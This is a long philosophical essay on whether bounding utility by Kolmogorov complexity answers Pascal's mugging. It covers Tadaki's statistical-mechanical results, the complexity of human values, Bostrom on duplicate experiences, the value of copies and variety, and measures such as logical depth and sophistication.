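The expectation becomes finite if the prior falls slightly faster with description length. Suppose each outcome x has a weight of 2^−(1+ε)K(x), where ε is a small positive number, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the expected value of K is the sum of K × 2^−εK × 2^−K. The product K × 2^−εK has a maximum, which is about 53 when ε is 0.01, and the factors 2^−K add up to at most 1, so the sum is at most that maximum.

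Tadaki published a more general form of this result in *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory* (2008). He treats the length of a program as the energy of a physical state and gives a program of length L the weight 2^−(L/T), where T corresponds to temperature. For computable T below 1, the sum of length times weight is finite. At T = 1, which gives the ordinary universal prior, that sum is infinite, although the weights still have a finite total. Above 1, the total of the weights is also infinite. A sequel, *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory III* (2009), compares the divergence above 1 to a phase transition.

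Steeper weights don't make expected value finite for every utility function, because De Blanc's theorem still applies to unbounded computable ones. A function that reaches the exponential cap everywhere needs much steeper weights. Its terms are 2^K × 2^−(1+ε)K, or 2^−εK, and by Tadaki's theorem on sums of powers, their sum is finite only if ε is at least 1.

The drawback is that such an agent gives very little weight to long patternless sequences of coin tosses. This is not one of Tadaki's results, but it follows from the same arithmetic. Under the universal prior, each patternless sequence of n tosses has a weight of about 2^−n, and there are about 2^n of them, so these cancel, apart from a factor for describing n. This is why the universal prior can accommodate a fair coin and why its expected K is infinite. With the steeper weights, the patternless sequences have a total weight of about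 2^n × 2^−(1+ε)n, or 2^−εn, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Experience doesn't correct this. Suppose the agent has watched a fair coin for years and now considers the next million tosses. A million heads in a row would add only a few bits to the description of everything so far, while a patternless continuation would add about a million. If ε is 0.01, all the patternless continuations together are less probable than the million heads by a factor of about 2^10,000, up to a fixed factor. The number of earlier tosses doesn't affect this comparison, so when the tosses turn out patternless, the agent still makes the same prediction about the next million. By contrast, a participant in the discussion *Born rule or universal prior?* expects the universal prior to predict that a million quantum tosses will almost always have a K of about a million.

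De Blanc's example prior is much worse. At least half of all sequences of 20 tosses have a K of 19 or more, so every program that prints one of them is numbered 2^19 (524,288) or higher. The total weight of those sequences is at most 2^−524,287 before rescaling.

With a smaller ε, the problem appears only in worlds with more patternless bits. If ε = 10^−16, the penalty on 10^15 patternless bits is a factor of only about 0.93, which would barely affect an agent that never observes more than that. But choosing ε still fixes in advance roughly how much randomness the agent believes a world can contain. Whatever it observes, it treats worlds with far more than 1/ε patternless bits as practically impossible. The linear cap allows a world with 1/ε bits a value of up to c/ε, so the agent decides much as if value were bounded near that level. The original proposal doesn't specify what that level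 should be.

Applying the steeper weights to hypotheses instead of outcomes would let the agent learn that a coin is fair. "A fair coin, tossed n times" would then be a single hypothesis with a short description, but so would the coin-tossing stranger. The stranger hypothesis would have a weight of about 2^−(1+ε)K(n), up to a fixed factor, and the value at stake would still be about n × c. For n = 3^^^3, the extra factor of 2^−εK(n) is not nearly small enough to offset that value.

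If w(n) is the probability the agent gives to a world of n fair tosses, the agent's expected K is finite only if the sum of n × w(n) is finite. So w(n) has to become small compared with 1/n, even when n has a short name. One prior that meets this condition gives each length n a probability proportional to 1/n^3, and uses description length only to compare worlds of the same length. With this prior, the agent can learn that a coin is fair, and its expected K is finite. However, a world of length 3^^^3 now has a prior of about 1 in (3^^^3)^3, so no amount of evidence the agent could collect would persuade it that it lives in one.

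## Whether complicated human values resist unbounded growth

The linear cap leaves expected value infinite for anyone who uses the universal prior and whose values keep rising with the complexity of random results. But komponisto also claimed that human values obey the cap because they are complicated, and this could be true even if expected value is infinite. In *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, he suspected that the stranger's threat seems troubling because people forget how complicated value is. Later in the discussion, he suggested that one way to state the complexity of value thesis is that Kolmogorov complexity limits utility.

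### The thesis and the reasons for it

The thesis is usually stated differently. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* defines it as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules can't sum up what people care about. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, thinks that an AI that has to act well without observing people any further would need a utility function containing a large amount of data.

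Both pages quote the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. To test whether one item reduces to another, Yudkowsky imagines a powerful agent that cares about only one of them. If an agent that wants people to be happy can change the world only slightly, it might give them a little more freedom, because freedom tends to make people happier. With unlimited power, it would create a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. If someone objects to that result because the brains aren't free, they value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

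Yudkowsky also uses a counting argument against there being a simple formula behind the list. Fewer than one in 10^24 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, let alone to ten. This applies directly only to strings chosen at random, and human values were not chosen that way. The argument therefore creates a presumption against a short formula, and facts about the origin of human values could strengthen or weaken that presumption.

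Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* supplies some of those facts. Natural selection has a single criterion, how many copies of its genes an organism leaves. But an animal's brain can't represent that criterion, and even humans have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. So brains evolved separate rewards for things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sugar, fat, sex, status and learning. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards, and people still want them even when they no longer help with reproduction, which is why people eat sweets and use condoms.

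This history also creates a difficulty for the thesis, because K ignores running time. Yudkowsky grants that a Turing machine with perhaps 100 states might pick out human values by rerunning evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. A two-symbol machine of that size takes about 1,800 bits to write down. Yudkowsky counts only feasible and acceptable methods, and he excludes this one because it needs an unrealistic amount of computing and would involve terrible treatment of the minds it created. But the linear cap uses K without that restriction, and by that measure human values might have quite a short description.

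Some people doubt the thesis for other reasons. According to the LessWrong Wiki, the values relevant to morality might be a small and manageable subset of everything people care about. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, one commenter argued that simple values go naturally with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. He cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Another commenter replied that the gap was much smaller among specialists in the subject, at 42.5% to 38.2%.

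Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, look for evidence in psychology. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked for his reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap it for the rejected one. Most of the men didn't notice the swap and readily explained a choice they hadn't made. One reason given was "I like her smile", although the woman originally chosen looked solemn. In another study, researchers showed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere of a patient's brain, which surgeons had disconnected from the left. He got up, and when someone asked why, his left hemisphere produced the answer that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

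These studies show that people are often wrong about what they want and why. That makes their values hard to discover, but someone who misreports their reasons could still be following a simple rule. Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence from neuroscience is more relevant to the length of the rule. The brain seems to combine at least two ways of assigning value, one that repeats actions that were rewarded before and one that plans towards goals. It may also add up separate values for an object's many properties, and the result can shift with what a person is looking at or thinks they own.

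### Four meanings of "complex"

Suppose that the thesis is true. Whether it supports the cap depends on which of four things "complex" means:

- **A long value function.** The shortest program that calculates the value of a world has many bits. This is what the thesis claims.
- **Long outcomes.** The worlds that the function ranks highest have no short description.
- **An incompressible utility number.** The number assigned to a world is itself hard to describe.
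- **Slow growth.** Utility never gets far ahead of the description length of the world. This is what the cap requires.

Wei Dai's post argues that a value function with a long description can favor outcomes with short ones. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, which is matter arranged to experience pleasure and nothing else. The alien cares about this far more than all its other values. As long as it can't achieve this goal, it behaves much like a human. But if it handed its values to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become rather simple, even though the alien's value function is at least as long as a person's.

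Dai thinks that humans may resemble the alien. Most of our desires would be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, so the few that wouldn't could largely determine the future. (He assumes that values add together. A desire that is easy to satisfy would still matter if it multiplied the value of the others.) This weakens komponisto's argument. Whether utility outgrows description length depends on what happens in ever larger worlds, where most items on a list like Frankena's may no longer make a difference and the one or two that keep growing might be simple.

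In his post, komponisto compared the complexity of "3^^^^3 units of disutility" with the complexity of 3^^^^3. As numbers, these are equally easy to describe. A commenter replied that people who call value complex mean that what humans want has "no concise expression", not that a counter recording how far those wants are met would be hard to compress. The commenter thought the latter claim would make no sense. komponisto can accept this, since his proposal concerns the world that has the disutility. But the thesis that value is complex then doesn't give him the support he wanted, because it concerns the length of the value function and not how fast utility grows.

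The length of a value function's description and the function's rate of growth can vary independently. For example, a detailed rule that takes many bits to state could give each life a score between 0 and 1. The table combines short and long value functions with fast and slow growth.

| Value of a world | Length of the value function | Obeys the linear cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of paperclips | Short | No |
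| Number of paperclips, up to a million | Short | Yes |
| Total of all the lives' scores | Long | No |
| Average of all the lives' scores | Long | Yes |

The total and the average use the same scoring rule, so they contain the same detail about what makes a life good. A world with N copies of a life that scores 1 has a total of N, and the length of its description grows only with K(N), while the average never exceeds 1.

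### Searching with a copy of a brain

The objection that Wei Dai withdrew shows why a long value function can't enforce the cap. His program can contain a complete description of komponisto's brain and search for a scenario which that brain rates at −3^^^^3, so nobody has to write komponisto's values down as rules. The scenario's description is therefore no longer than the descriptions of the brain and 3^^^^3 combined, give or take a constant.

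Another commenter found the same problem and stated it as a theorem about any computable function. If a program can calculate the utility function U, and some world is worth more than N, then there is a world x worth more than N for which

K(x) ≤ K(U) + K(N) + a constant

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that calculates U. This is the same search for valuable worlds as before, with K(U) as a separate term. That term appears once and doesn't grow with N, so a complicated value function adds a fixed number of bits to the description and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

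Suppose human values take 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, to describe. A program that searches for a world worth at least 4^j is then about 10^15 + 2 log j bits long, and that world contributes at least 2^−(10^15) × 4^j / j^2 to the expected utility. This lower bound passes 1 when j − log j reaches 5 × 10^14, at j = 500,000,000,000,049. Describing that value of j adds only about 98 bits to the 10^15, and each further increase of 1 in j multiplies the bound by almost four.

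The stranger doesn't need to count up to that j. At the crossing point a world is worth about 2^(10^15), which is tiny next to his number. Komponisto's reply works against a computable utility function only if a world with 3^^^^3 units of disutility needs about 3^^^^3 bits of description. The value function itself would then have to be about 3^^^^3 bits long, which is more than any brain could hold. Even if a brain could hold it, the stranger could name a larger number by adding another arrow.

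If human values are complex and no short program happens to produce a very good world, as Yudkowsky believes, the shortest descriptions of very good worlds must include much of what makes them good. This is a reason to doubt that a crude instruction to an AI would turn out well, and Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends having AI systems learn values from people in detail instead. But a program needs to include this information about values only once, however much value it then searches for.

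### Could a brain's values be uncomputable?

The inequality assumes that U is computable, so an unbounded utility function that obeys the linear cap must be uncomputable. Wei Dai withdrew his objection after komponisto pointed out that a brain that assigned utility according to Kolmogorov complexity couldn't compute those utilities. The commenter who stated the theorem called the same consequence a massive problem with the proposal.

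A problem arises if "values" means the judgments that a living brain would make. A brain that fits into 10^15 bits has at most 2^(10^15) different states, so it can give worlds at most that many different ratings. One of those ratings is the highest and one is the lowest, so on this reading a person's values are bounded, and they stay within the cap only because they are bounded.

Giving the person unlimited paper and time removes the limit on her ratings, so she could follow a rule such as subtracting one for every death. If a computer can simulate a brain, it can also simulate a person working through a stack of paper, so her rule is computable and breaks the cap. Random noise in the brain doesn't change this. Muehlhauser and Helm report that the firing rates of neurons vary at random, and that an economic model of human choice will therefore need a random element. Noise might make her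 rate the same world differently on two occasions, but it gives no reason for her ratings to follow K.

komponisto partly conceded the point. When Wei Dai asked whether he would assign −3^^^^3 to any scenario, he answered that he probably wouldn't, if "you" referred strictly to his current human brain. He left open what a more complex, enhanced version of that brain might do. His proposal therefore has to be about idealised values, the ones a person would have after improvement or reflection.

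### Idealised values

Muehlhauser and Helm discuss theories on which what is good for someone is what she would want if she knew more and had thought more. They mention Yudkowsky's proposal to program an AI with humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished to be.

If reflection has a definite end, such as after a million years inside a simulation, its results are computable whenever the person is, though the program takes longer to run. Uncomputable values can appear only if reflection goes on forever and the values are defined as whatever it eventually settles on.

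It is mathematically possible for computable ratings to settle into uncomputable values. Suppose someone rates each world x by the length of the shortest program she has found so far that prints it, and she never stops searching. Her ratings on any given day are computable, and her rating of each world eventually settles at K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints it. These settled values are uncomputable and unbounded, but they stay within the linear cap.

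But endless reflection can just as easily lead to values that exceed the cap. Someone else might rate a world with n happy lives by the largest number that any program of at most n bits has printed so far. Her ratings rise over time and settle at BB(n), which is also uncomputable and grows faster than any computable function. So being uncomputable doesn't guarantee that values stay below K for every world.

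A person's values break the cap if she concludes that each additional happy life of a kind that a program can recognise adds at least a fixed amount of value to an otherwise empty world. This one principle is enough, however uncomputable her other judgments are. Unbounded values can obey the cap only if she rejects every principle of this sort, for both good and bad things.

Nothing in the accounts of reflection suggests that it would have this result. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that extrapolation would remove contradictions and make people's values more alike. They also think it might make values simpler, since someone who could choose her own preferences might drop accidental products of evolution, such as a craving for ice cream. This would shorten the description of the value function, but that has no obvious connection with how fast utility grows.

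### Choosing by values one cannot compute

An uncomputable utility function can still guide some choices. komponisto pointed out that the same difficulty arises when probability depends on complexity, and people who recommend the universal prior know it is uncomputable. They treat it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Someone could treat her utility function the same way.

How well this would work depends on what she can find out. Suppose her mind, with every method she has for judging worlds, fits into 10^15 bits, and she never makes a mistake. A program could contain a copy of her mind, show it one world after another, and print the first one that the copy confirms is worth at least n × c. That world's description would be at most about 10^15 + 2 log n bits long. But under the linear cap, a world worth at least n × c has a description of at least n bits, so n can't exceed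 10^15 by more than about a hundred plus a constant. She can never confirm that any particular world is worth much more than 10^15 × c, although infinitely many are.

She might still be confident about gambles. If her utility is proportional to K, she knows that 10^20 coin tosses will almost certainly produce a world worth far more than 10^15 c, even though she can't confirm it for the resulting world. If she cares only about the number of planets, coin tosses don't help. No random process with a description much shorter than n bits is likely to produce a number above BB(n), because a program could work out which numbers the process is likely to produce and print one at least as large as most of them. She would know that enough planets are worth more than 10^15 c, but neither she nor any machine she could build would be likely to produce a large enough number.

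The comparison with the universal prior is also limited, because a prior can be a standard that someone adopts for forming beliefs, whereas komponisto claimed to describe the values people already have. If one uncomputable function is the correct description of a person's values, some fact about her must make it correct. Her choices can't be that fact, because she will express only finitely many strict preferences in her life. If the gambles involved have finite expected utility, cutting her utility function off at a high enough level gives a bounded function that agrees with all of those preferences.

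### Whether people have a utility function

Utilities of this size may not describe anything in people. One participant in komponisto's discussion was suspicious of talk of a person's "the utility function" because people's preferences change from minute to minute, what they do differs from what they say they want, and they are bad at calculating probabilities. The participant suggested speaking of a utility function that approximates a person's preferences, and leaving "approximates" vague.

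Muehlhauser and Helm agree that people's choices are inconsistent, since people can choose differently between the same options when the wording changes. But they suggest that each person may have something like a hidden utility function in the part of the brain that plans towards goals. Older and cruder systems also influence choices, so behaviour doesn't express the function consistently. If this is right, researchers might be able to read a person's utility function from her brain, even though economists have failed to extract one from behaviour.

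Discovering a utility function in the planning system would help less than it seems, because the function would belong to a finite physical mechanism and the argument about a limited number of ratings would apply to it. It could satisfy the cap by being bounded. For anything else, komponisto would again need an idealised version, and the neuroscience would not show how that version treats worlds too large for the brain to consider.

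If people have only approximate utility functions, many functions fit them about equally well, including some in which the total badness of deaths levels off and some in which it grows without limit. The participant who preferred to speak of approximation thought it plausible that every function that fits a human being is bounded, but said nobody yet knows. Introspection is unlikely to settle the question. In his exchange with jsteinhardt about tiny probabilities, komponisto admitted that he wasn't good enough at introspection to know what his values would look like after "superintelligent extrapolation on galactic scales". The experiment with the photographs supports his caution, since most of those men couldn't give a reliable account of a choice they had made moments before. The same caution applies to anyone who feels certain that 3^^^3 deaths would be vastly worse than a billion.

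## Whether copies, variety and organisation add value

People can't tell by introspection how fast their idealised values grow, but their judgements about simpler cases may give some indication. The linear cap allows a world to have great value only if its description is long. A world of identical lives has a short description, so it can have little value however many lives it contains. The cap would therefore suit people who think that repetition adds little value and complexity adds a lot.

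### Counting identical lives once

Michael Vassar's rule counts any number of identical lives as one, so the stranger's victims must all be different for each to count separately. One commenter in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging* asked how likely it was that 3^^^^3 different conscious beings could exist without some of them being in effect simulations of others.

There are fewer than 3^^^^3 possible human lives, but more than enough for the stranger's threat to work. Suppose a woman hears the result of a coin toss every 42 minutes for 80 years. That comes to about a million tosses, and each sequence of results makes a different life, so at least 2^1,000,000 distinct lives are possible. The stranger can threaten to kill one person for each of them. This threat is about as easy to describe as the original one, since a short loop can run through all the sequences. If describing it takes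 10,000 bits, as before, the expected loss is about 2^990,000 distinct lives. Vassar's rule does limit how much the stranger can threaten, but the limit is so high that the expected loss still far outweighs the five dollars.

One could object that lives which differ only in some coin tosses are almost copies, and should count for little more than one life. In the LessWrong post *Complexity based moral values*, Dmytry suggests that people value a group of lives roughly as they would judge the complexity of all of them together. If two people have little in common, their joint complexity is close to the sum of their separate complexities, so their values add up in the usual way. The more information they share, the further the total falls below the sum. If K measures the complexity, a second life that differs from the first in one bit out of 10^15 adds only about 50 bits, enough to give the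 position of that bit.

This handles near-copies smoothly, but it also makes a person's life worth less the more ordinary that person is. To one commenter on *Pascal's Mugging*, complexity seemed to capture some of what people value in a life, such as unique experiences and depth of character, and destroying 100 atom-for-atom identical people seemed less bad than destroying 100 different ones. But the commenter also imagined choosing whether to save a uniquely damaged sociopath or a hard-working, balding office worker from an oncoming train. The sociopath may well be harder to describe, but hardly anyone would save him for that reason.

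### Two brains in the same state

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He argues that they have two, a view he calls Duplication. He calls the opposing view Unification.

Part of his case is ethical. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason to object to making it. Unification also implies that torture does no harm if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already exists somewhere else.

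That condition might hold. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, and random processes have some chance of producing a brain in any given state. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state would then occur somewhere, whatever anyone does, so if Unification were true, nobody could cause a new pain or pleasure.

He also argues that unification, the view that identical experiences are really one experience, would stop observations from being evidence in a large enough universe. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in such a universe some deluded observers see a reading of 3.1 degrees. Seeing 2.7 is evidence that the true temperature is 2.7 because, if it is, the observers who see 2.7 vastly outnumber the deluded ones. Under unification, there is exactly one experience of each possible kind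 whatever the temperature is, so the reading is no longer evidence about the temperature. Unification would also make a person's consciousness depend on what happens in distant galaxies. Someone's brain might start producing experiences at 10:32 pm, on reaching a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34.

Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same inputs. Someone swaps small matching parts of the brains, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would end up on the other side of the table without there being any moment when you crossed it. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where a person is. Throughout the operation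 there are two lumps of brain matter, and each can have its own experience.

Duplication has its own odd consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a computer that runs a conscious mind. He imagines splitting each of its wires lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. Once the insulation is complete, the two halves work independently, so there are two computers and two experiences. If the mind was in pain, there is now twice as much pain, although both halves run the same program as before. Bostrom accepts this, and argues that with imperfect insulation the number of identical experiences need not be a whole number. Someone who can't believe that insulation makes anything twice as bad has a reason to prefer Vassar's rule.

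Vassar's rule doesn't require Unification, because it concerns the value of experiences, not their number. A person could agree that there are two pains and still hold that two identical pains are no worse than one. The arguments about the background radiation and 10:32 pm wouldn't count against this position, but the ethical arguments would. The position still implies that a second person's agony makes nothing worse if it is identical to the first person's, and that no act matters in a universe where every life already occurs.

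In a reply on a mailing list, Bruno (2008) called the argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking". This is a fair complaint about an argument for how many experiences exist, since the facts may leave no room for ethics. It is less fair when the argument is used against Vassar's rule, because a rule about value must be tested against judgements about value, and one that makes torture harmless gets a very clear case wrong. Bruno thinks that ethics survives because some histories are common and others rare, even if all of them occur. But measuring how common a history is requires counting its duplicates, which Vassar's rule doesn't allow.

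Infinite worlds are also a problem for people who count every duplicate. Bostrom shows in *Infinite Ethics* that if value is a sum over everyone in an infinite world, ending world hunger and causing a famine are equally good, because a finite change makes no difference to an infinite total. The objection about the second agony is a worse problem for Vassar's rule than infinite worlds are, because it applies even when only two people exist.

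### A hundred copies of one simulation

Vassar's rule fits people's intuitions better when the question is survival. Wei Dai's post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a world in which all humans live in a simulation. There are 100 identical copies of the simulation, which run separately but never differ. The organisation that maintains them is almost out of money. It can either shut down 99 copies and keep one running until the end of the universe, or make a bet with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

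The expected number of surviving copies is one in either case, so someone who values each copy equally should be indifferent. Dai would rather keep one copy for certain, and guesses that most people would too. He attributes this to an intuition that losing copies matters little as long as one of them continues. He thinks the same intuition explains why people see little value in a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of a single blissful mind.

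Some commenters attributed the preference to ordinary risk aversion. One reply was that this needs an explanation too. People avoid risks with money because their first $100 helps them more than their last, but it isn't obvious why the first simulation should add more value than the hundredth.

The preference is weaker evidence for the cap than it looks. If a world with no surviving copies is worth 0, preferring the certain copy shows only that 100 copies are worth less than 100 times as much as one. A woman might value each surviving copy at 1 and add a bonus of 50 if humanity survives at all. For her, the certain copy is worth 51, while the bet is worth 1% of 150, or 1.5. She strongly prefers the certain copy, yet each further copy adds 1 to her total, so enough copies would take it past the cap.

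A commenter changed the example so that somebody with more money is certain to keep another 50 copies running, and thought that indifference now looked more reasonable. The woman with the bonus would be indifferent because both options are now worth 101 to her, and a follower of Vassar's rule would be indifferent because humanity survives either way. Telling these two views apart requires changing the odds in the original case. If a person would give up the certain copy for a 99% chance of keeping all 100, the other 99 copies must add at least 1% to the value of having one. A strict follower of Vassar's rule would refuse that trade.

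The comments contain other cases with the same ambiguity. If there were nine identical Bobs and one Alice, and eight people had to die, it would seem wrong to pick the eight at random instead of keeping Alice and one Bob. Two copies of one book also don't seem twice as important as one copy of another, equally good book. These judgements show that something is lost when the last copy is destroyed, but not how much the other copies are worth.

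Dai has also compared indifference to large numbers with boredom. Few people would pay 100 times as much to see a film 100 times as to see it once, and few would pay 100 times as much to save 100 strangers as to save one. Boredom with the film seems sensible, whereas Yudkowsky treats the attitude to strangers as a mistake. Perhaps a film matters only because of the feelings it gives the viewer, while a stranger's life matters regardless of how the rescuer feels. If so, the rescuer's fading emotions don't measure the value of the lives.

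Boredom is even weaker evidence about whether exact copies add value. A viewer gets bored when she rewatches a film because she remembers it. If someone ran 100 simulations of her first viewing, she would enjoy it just as much in each of them.

### The older case for variety

The idea that variety makes a world better dates back at least to the thirteenth century. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas argued that God made many kinds of creature because no single creature could adequately represent God's goodness, and each supplies something that the others lack. He also argued, in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, that adding species contributes more to the goodness of the universe than adding individuals of one species. In an early commentary, he held that although an angel is better than a stone, a universe of angels and other things is better than one of angels alone.

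Leibniz makes a similar point in section 124 of his *Theodicy* (1710). He grants that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but denies that God had reason to produce nothing else. He argues that multiplying one thing, however noble, would be a kind of poverty. His examples include a library of a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil and a diet of nothing but partridges.

The library is a good argument about books, but it doesn't transfer easily to lives. The thousandth Virgil is useless to a single reader, who needs only one copy, but it might be very useful in a city with a thousand readers. A life has value for the person who lives it, and a person with 999 duplicates has as much to lose as anyone else.

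Franz Brentano, and later Roderick Chisholm, turned the idea into a general principle of value, the good of variety. Other things being equal, a combination of two unlike goods is better than a combination of two like ones. If seeing a certain painting and hearing a certain symphony are equally good, it is better to do each once than to see the painting twice. The principle ranks the second viewing below something new, but doesn't imply that it is worthless.

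Someone can accept all of this and still assign values that exceed the cap. Suppose the second copy of a life adds half as much value as the first, the third adds a third as much, and so on. A new kind of life is then always better than another copy, and a trillion copies are worth only about 28 times as much as one. But the total grows like the logarithm of the number of copies, which is a computable function with no upper limit. As shown earlier, the cap requires the value of copies to grow more slowly than every such function. Aquinas, Leibniz, Brentano and Chisholm give reasons to prefer variety to repetition, but none of their reasons requires value to grow that slowly.

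### Noise

Under the cap, complexity can also add a lot of value. *Complexity based moral values* argues that people already judge by complexity. Dmytry is much more repelled by pleasure from "wire, resistor, and battery" than by pleasure from rich experiences, and thinks its simplicity makes it repellent.

K is a poor measure of this kind of complexity, because it is highest for noise. A book of random letters takes more bits to describe than any novel of the same length, but people would rather read the novel. Dmytry recognises that K is large for random values. When a commenter pointed out that pursuing complexity at face value would mean pursuing entropy, Dmytry agreed, and added that heating people to the highest possible temperature or throwing them into a black hole would maximise entropy.

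Other commenters doubted that complexity is what people want, even when there is no noise. One said that people want each other to be happy for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple. They want you to enjoy a work of art, not to be happy because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars you passed is prime. Dmytry answered that the rule about cars is very simple compared with the image recognition involved in enjoying art. The commenter then asked whether Dmytry would take a pill that tied happiness to an unrelated function far more complicated than the present one. If complexity were what mattered, the pill would be an improvement. Another thought that the things humans value are complex, but that this complexity is a result, not a goal in itself.

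The cap is only an upper limit, so komponisto doesn't have to say that noise is valuable. But noise can still raise the limit. Suppose a world contains N happy people and a vast cloud of dust that never affects them. If the dust is patternless and takes 3^^^^3 bits to describe, the linear cap allows this world a value of 3^^^^3 × c. If the dust forms a neat grid, the limit falls to about c × K(N), plus a constant. The dust makes no difference to anyone, so presumably the two worlds are equally good, and both must stay under the lower limit. A longer description therefore allows a world more value only if the extra length describes something that matters.

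### Every possible life

A world's complexity could also lie in the lives themselves. Suppose a program can generate good lives that differ in n independent either-or choices, such as where the person grows up, whom she meets, what work she does and what music she loves. There are then 2^n different lives. Specifying one of them takes about n bits, in addition to the C bits of the program that turns the choices into a life.

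A world that contains every combination is much easier to describe, because a program that runs through them all needs only n as input, which takes about 2 log n bits. The library in Jorge Luis Borges's story *The Library of Babel* likewise holds every possible book of 1,312,000 characters in a 25-symbol alphabet. Specifying a typical book takes about six million bits, but one short sentence can specify the whole collection.

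The table shows how widely the number of distinct lives and the length of the description can diverge. It assumes that n is a million and treats C as the same for every world with people in it.

| World | Distinct lives | Description length (about) |
|---|---|---|
| One simple life, copied 3^^^3 times | 1 | C + 616 bits |
| One life chosen at random | 1 | C + 1 million bits |
| A thousand lives chosen at random | 1,000 | C + 1 billion bits |
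| Every possible life | 2^1,000,000 | C + 40 bits |
| A billion patternless bits, with no lives | 0 | 1 billion bits |

A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging* introduced the limit on utility as a "suitable generalization" of Vassar's rule. The two have similar effects for worlds of copies but very different effects for the world of every possible life. If each distinct life is worth 1, Vassar's rule makes this world worth 2^1,000,000. Under the linear cap, it can be worth at most c × (C + 40), which is less than the limit for a single life chosen at random.

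If adding a new and different good life never makes a world worse, the low limit on this world also applies to smaller ones. A world with a thousand of the lives can't be worth more than the world with all of them, so it can't be worth more than c × (C + 40) either. The argument about copies of a planet then applies to variety too. For any n, some larger number has a short name, and the world of every life that varies in that many ways has a short description. So once value reaches about c × C, it can rise only more slowly than every computable function that grows without limit, even if every additional life is different from all the others.

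A defender of the cap could say that adding good lives can make a world worse, but the consequences are hard to accept. If someone picks half of the 2^n lives at random, describing the selection takes about 2^n bits, so the cap allows that world a value of up to about 2^n × c. Adding the other half lowers the limit to c × (C + 2 log n). If the first world's value is anywhere near its limit, the added lives must make things immensely worse, even though each is good for the person who lives it.

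In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz held that the most perfect world is the one that is simplest in its hypotheses and richest in phenomena. By this standard, a short description counts in favour of a rich world, whereas under the cap it limits the world's value. Leibniz would still have rejected the world of every possible life, because he didn't believe that everything possible could exist together.

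### Depth, sophistication and organic unity

K may be the wrong measure of complexity. Other measures give low scores to both noise and repetition, which is closer to what people mean by complexity.

**Logical depth**, which the physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett defined in 1988, is roughly how long the shortest programs that produce a piece of data take to run. The definition also counts programs slightly longer than the shortest, so that saving a few bits can't change the result much. A row of identical letters is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. Random letters are also shallow, because no program for them is much shorter than one that contains the letters and copies them out, which is quick. Bennett's example of something deeper is a table of the positions of the moon and planets. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting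 positions, but it saves its owner a long calculation. He suggested that the value of a message lies in the work it saves the receiver.

Depth can't replace K in the cap, though, because a short program can run for an enormous time. At least one 10,000-bit string can't be printed within 3^^^3 steps by any program shorter than 10,000 bits, because there are fewer than 2^10,000 such programs. A program of perhaps 3,000 bits can find the first such string by running all the programs shorter than 10,000 bits for 3^^^3 steps each. Every program that prints the string faster is at least 10,000 bits long, so the string has a depth of more than 3^^^3 steps. If value could rise in proportion to depth, an object with a 3,000-bit description could be worth more than 3^^^3, and the stranger's argument would work again. With larger numbers and longer strings, the expected value would also diverge. And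 the string would look like noise to anyone who saw it, so depth doesn't seem to measure value either.

**Sophistication** separates the pattern in an object from its accidental details. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains it in the comments on his *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*. The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest description of a set of which x is a typical member, meaning that x has no special features beyond those the whole set shares. Aaronson's own version also limits computing time. Noise has low sophistication because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, which has a short description.

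Aaronson's example is cream being stirred into coffee. The arrangement is simple before stirring. Once it is fully mixed, the particles' positions are random but the arrangement is otherwise uninteresting. In between, the cream forms complicated tendrils. He expects sophistication to rise and then fall, although this looks difficult to prove. A simpler approach is to blur the picture and measure the K of the result, but unlike sophistication, this can miss real structure that the blurring destroys. For instance, if we replace each 0 in a message with 01 and each 1 with 10, each resulting pair contains one 0 and one 1, so the message looks uniform after blurring, whatever it originally said.

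Sophistication is a better limit on value than K. It never exceeds K by more than a constant, so a utility function that stays below it also obeys the linear cap. It also handles the case of the stranger who tosses 3^^^3 coins to choose a world. Almost every sequence of results is a typical member of the set of all sequences, and that set has a short description. The offer therefore almost always leads to a world of low sophistication and limited value.

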